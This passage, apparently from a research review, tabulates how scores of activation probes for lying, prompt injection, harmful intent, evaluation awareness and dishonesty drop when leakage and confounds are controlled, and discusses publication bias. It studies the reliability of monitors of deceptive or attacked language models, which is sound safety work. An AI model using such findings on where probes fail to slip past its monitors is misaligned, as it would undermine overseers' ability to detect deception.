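Figures are AUROCs unless the table says otherwise.

| Result | Looser test | Stricter test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leakage removed** | | | |
| Corrupted arithmetic, five models (Goel and colleagues) | 0.991–0.997 | 0.992–0.998 | Folds grouped by problem |
| Fine-tuning control (*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*) | Near 1 | 0.99–1.00 | Identical vectors grouped |
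| Encoded harmful content, Llama Guard (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.985 | 0.845 | Prompts held out |
| **Confound removed or reversed** | | | |
| Prompt injection, median of six models (Kale and Vishwanath) | 0.99 | 0.87 | Attacks compared with clean twins |
| "Did you lie?" probe (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | Both answers given the same prompt |
| Probe trained on replies to the same prompt (same study) | 0.906 | 0.901 | Both answers given the same prompt |
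| Chat requests called evaluation (Devbunova) | 0% | 94.5% | Requests rewritten in benchmark format |
| Harmful requests, accuracy (Wang and colleagues) | 99.3% | 21.0% | Harmful content replaced, structure kept |
| **New kinds of data** | | | |
| Harmful intent, dense probe (Smith and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.999 | New datasets and jailbreaks |
| Harmful intent, shortfall of the SAE reconstruction (same study) | 0.002 | 0.048 | New datasets and jailbreaks |
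| Malicious prompts (David and Fomin, on earlier work) | — | 0.08–0.16 lower | Whole datasets held out |
| Synthetic dishonesty (same study as the fine-tuning control) | At least 0.9997 | 0.52–0.59 | Questions paraphrased |

The result in the last row is less certain than it appears because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment. The models in the paraphrase test may therefore have been fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment.

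Only three of these studies isolate leakage in a safety probe, and only one found a large effect. Counting the nested cross-validation check in *The Confidence Manifold* would add another small effect. Scores often fall much more when researchers control for confounds or test on new data, as in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection audit.

These studies may not be typical. Researchers who check for leakage probably make fewer mistakes, which would make leakage look less harmful than it is elsewhere. Publication could bias the picture in either direction, because a large drop is easier to publish than a difference of 0.003, but a team whose result disappears after a correction may never publish it.

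The table doesn't give a meaningful average shrinkage, because any average would depend mostly on which rows it included. The rows mix AUROCs, accuracies and false-alarm rates, and some show one of the largest falls in a study while others show a median. The shared-prompt test also reverses a confound instead of just removing it.
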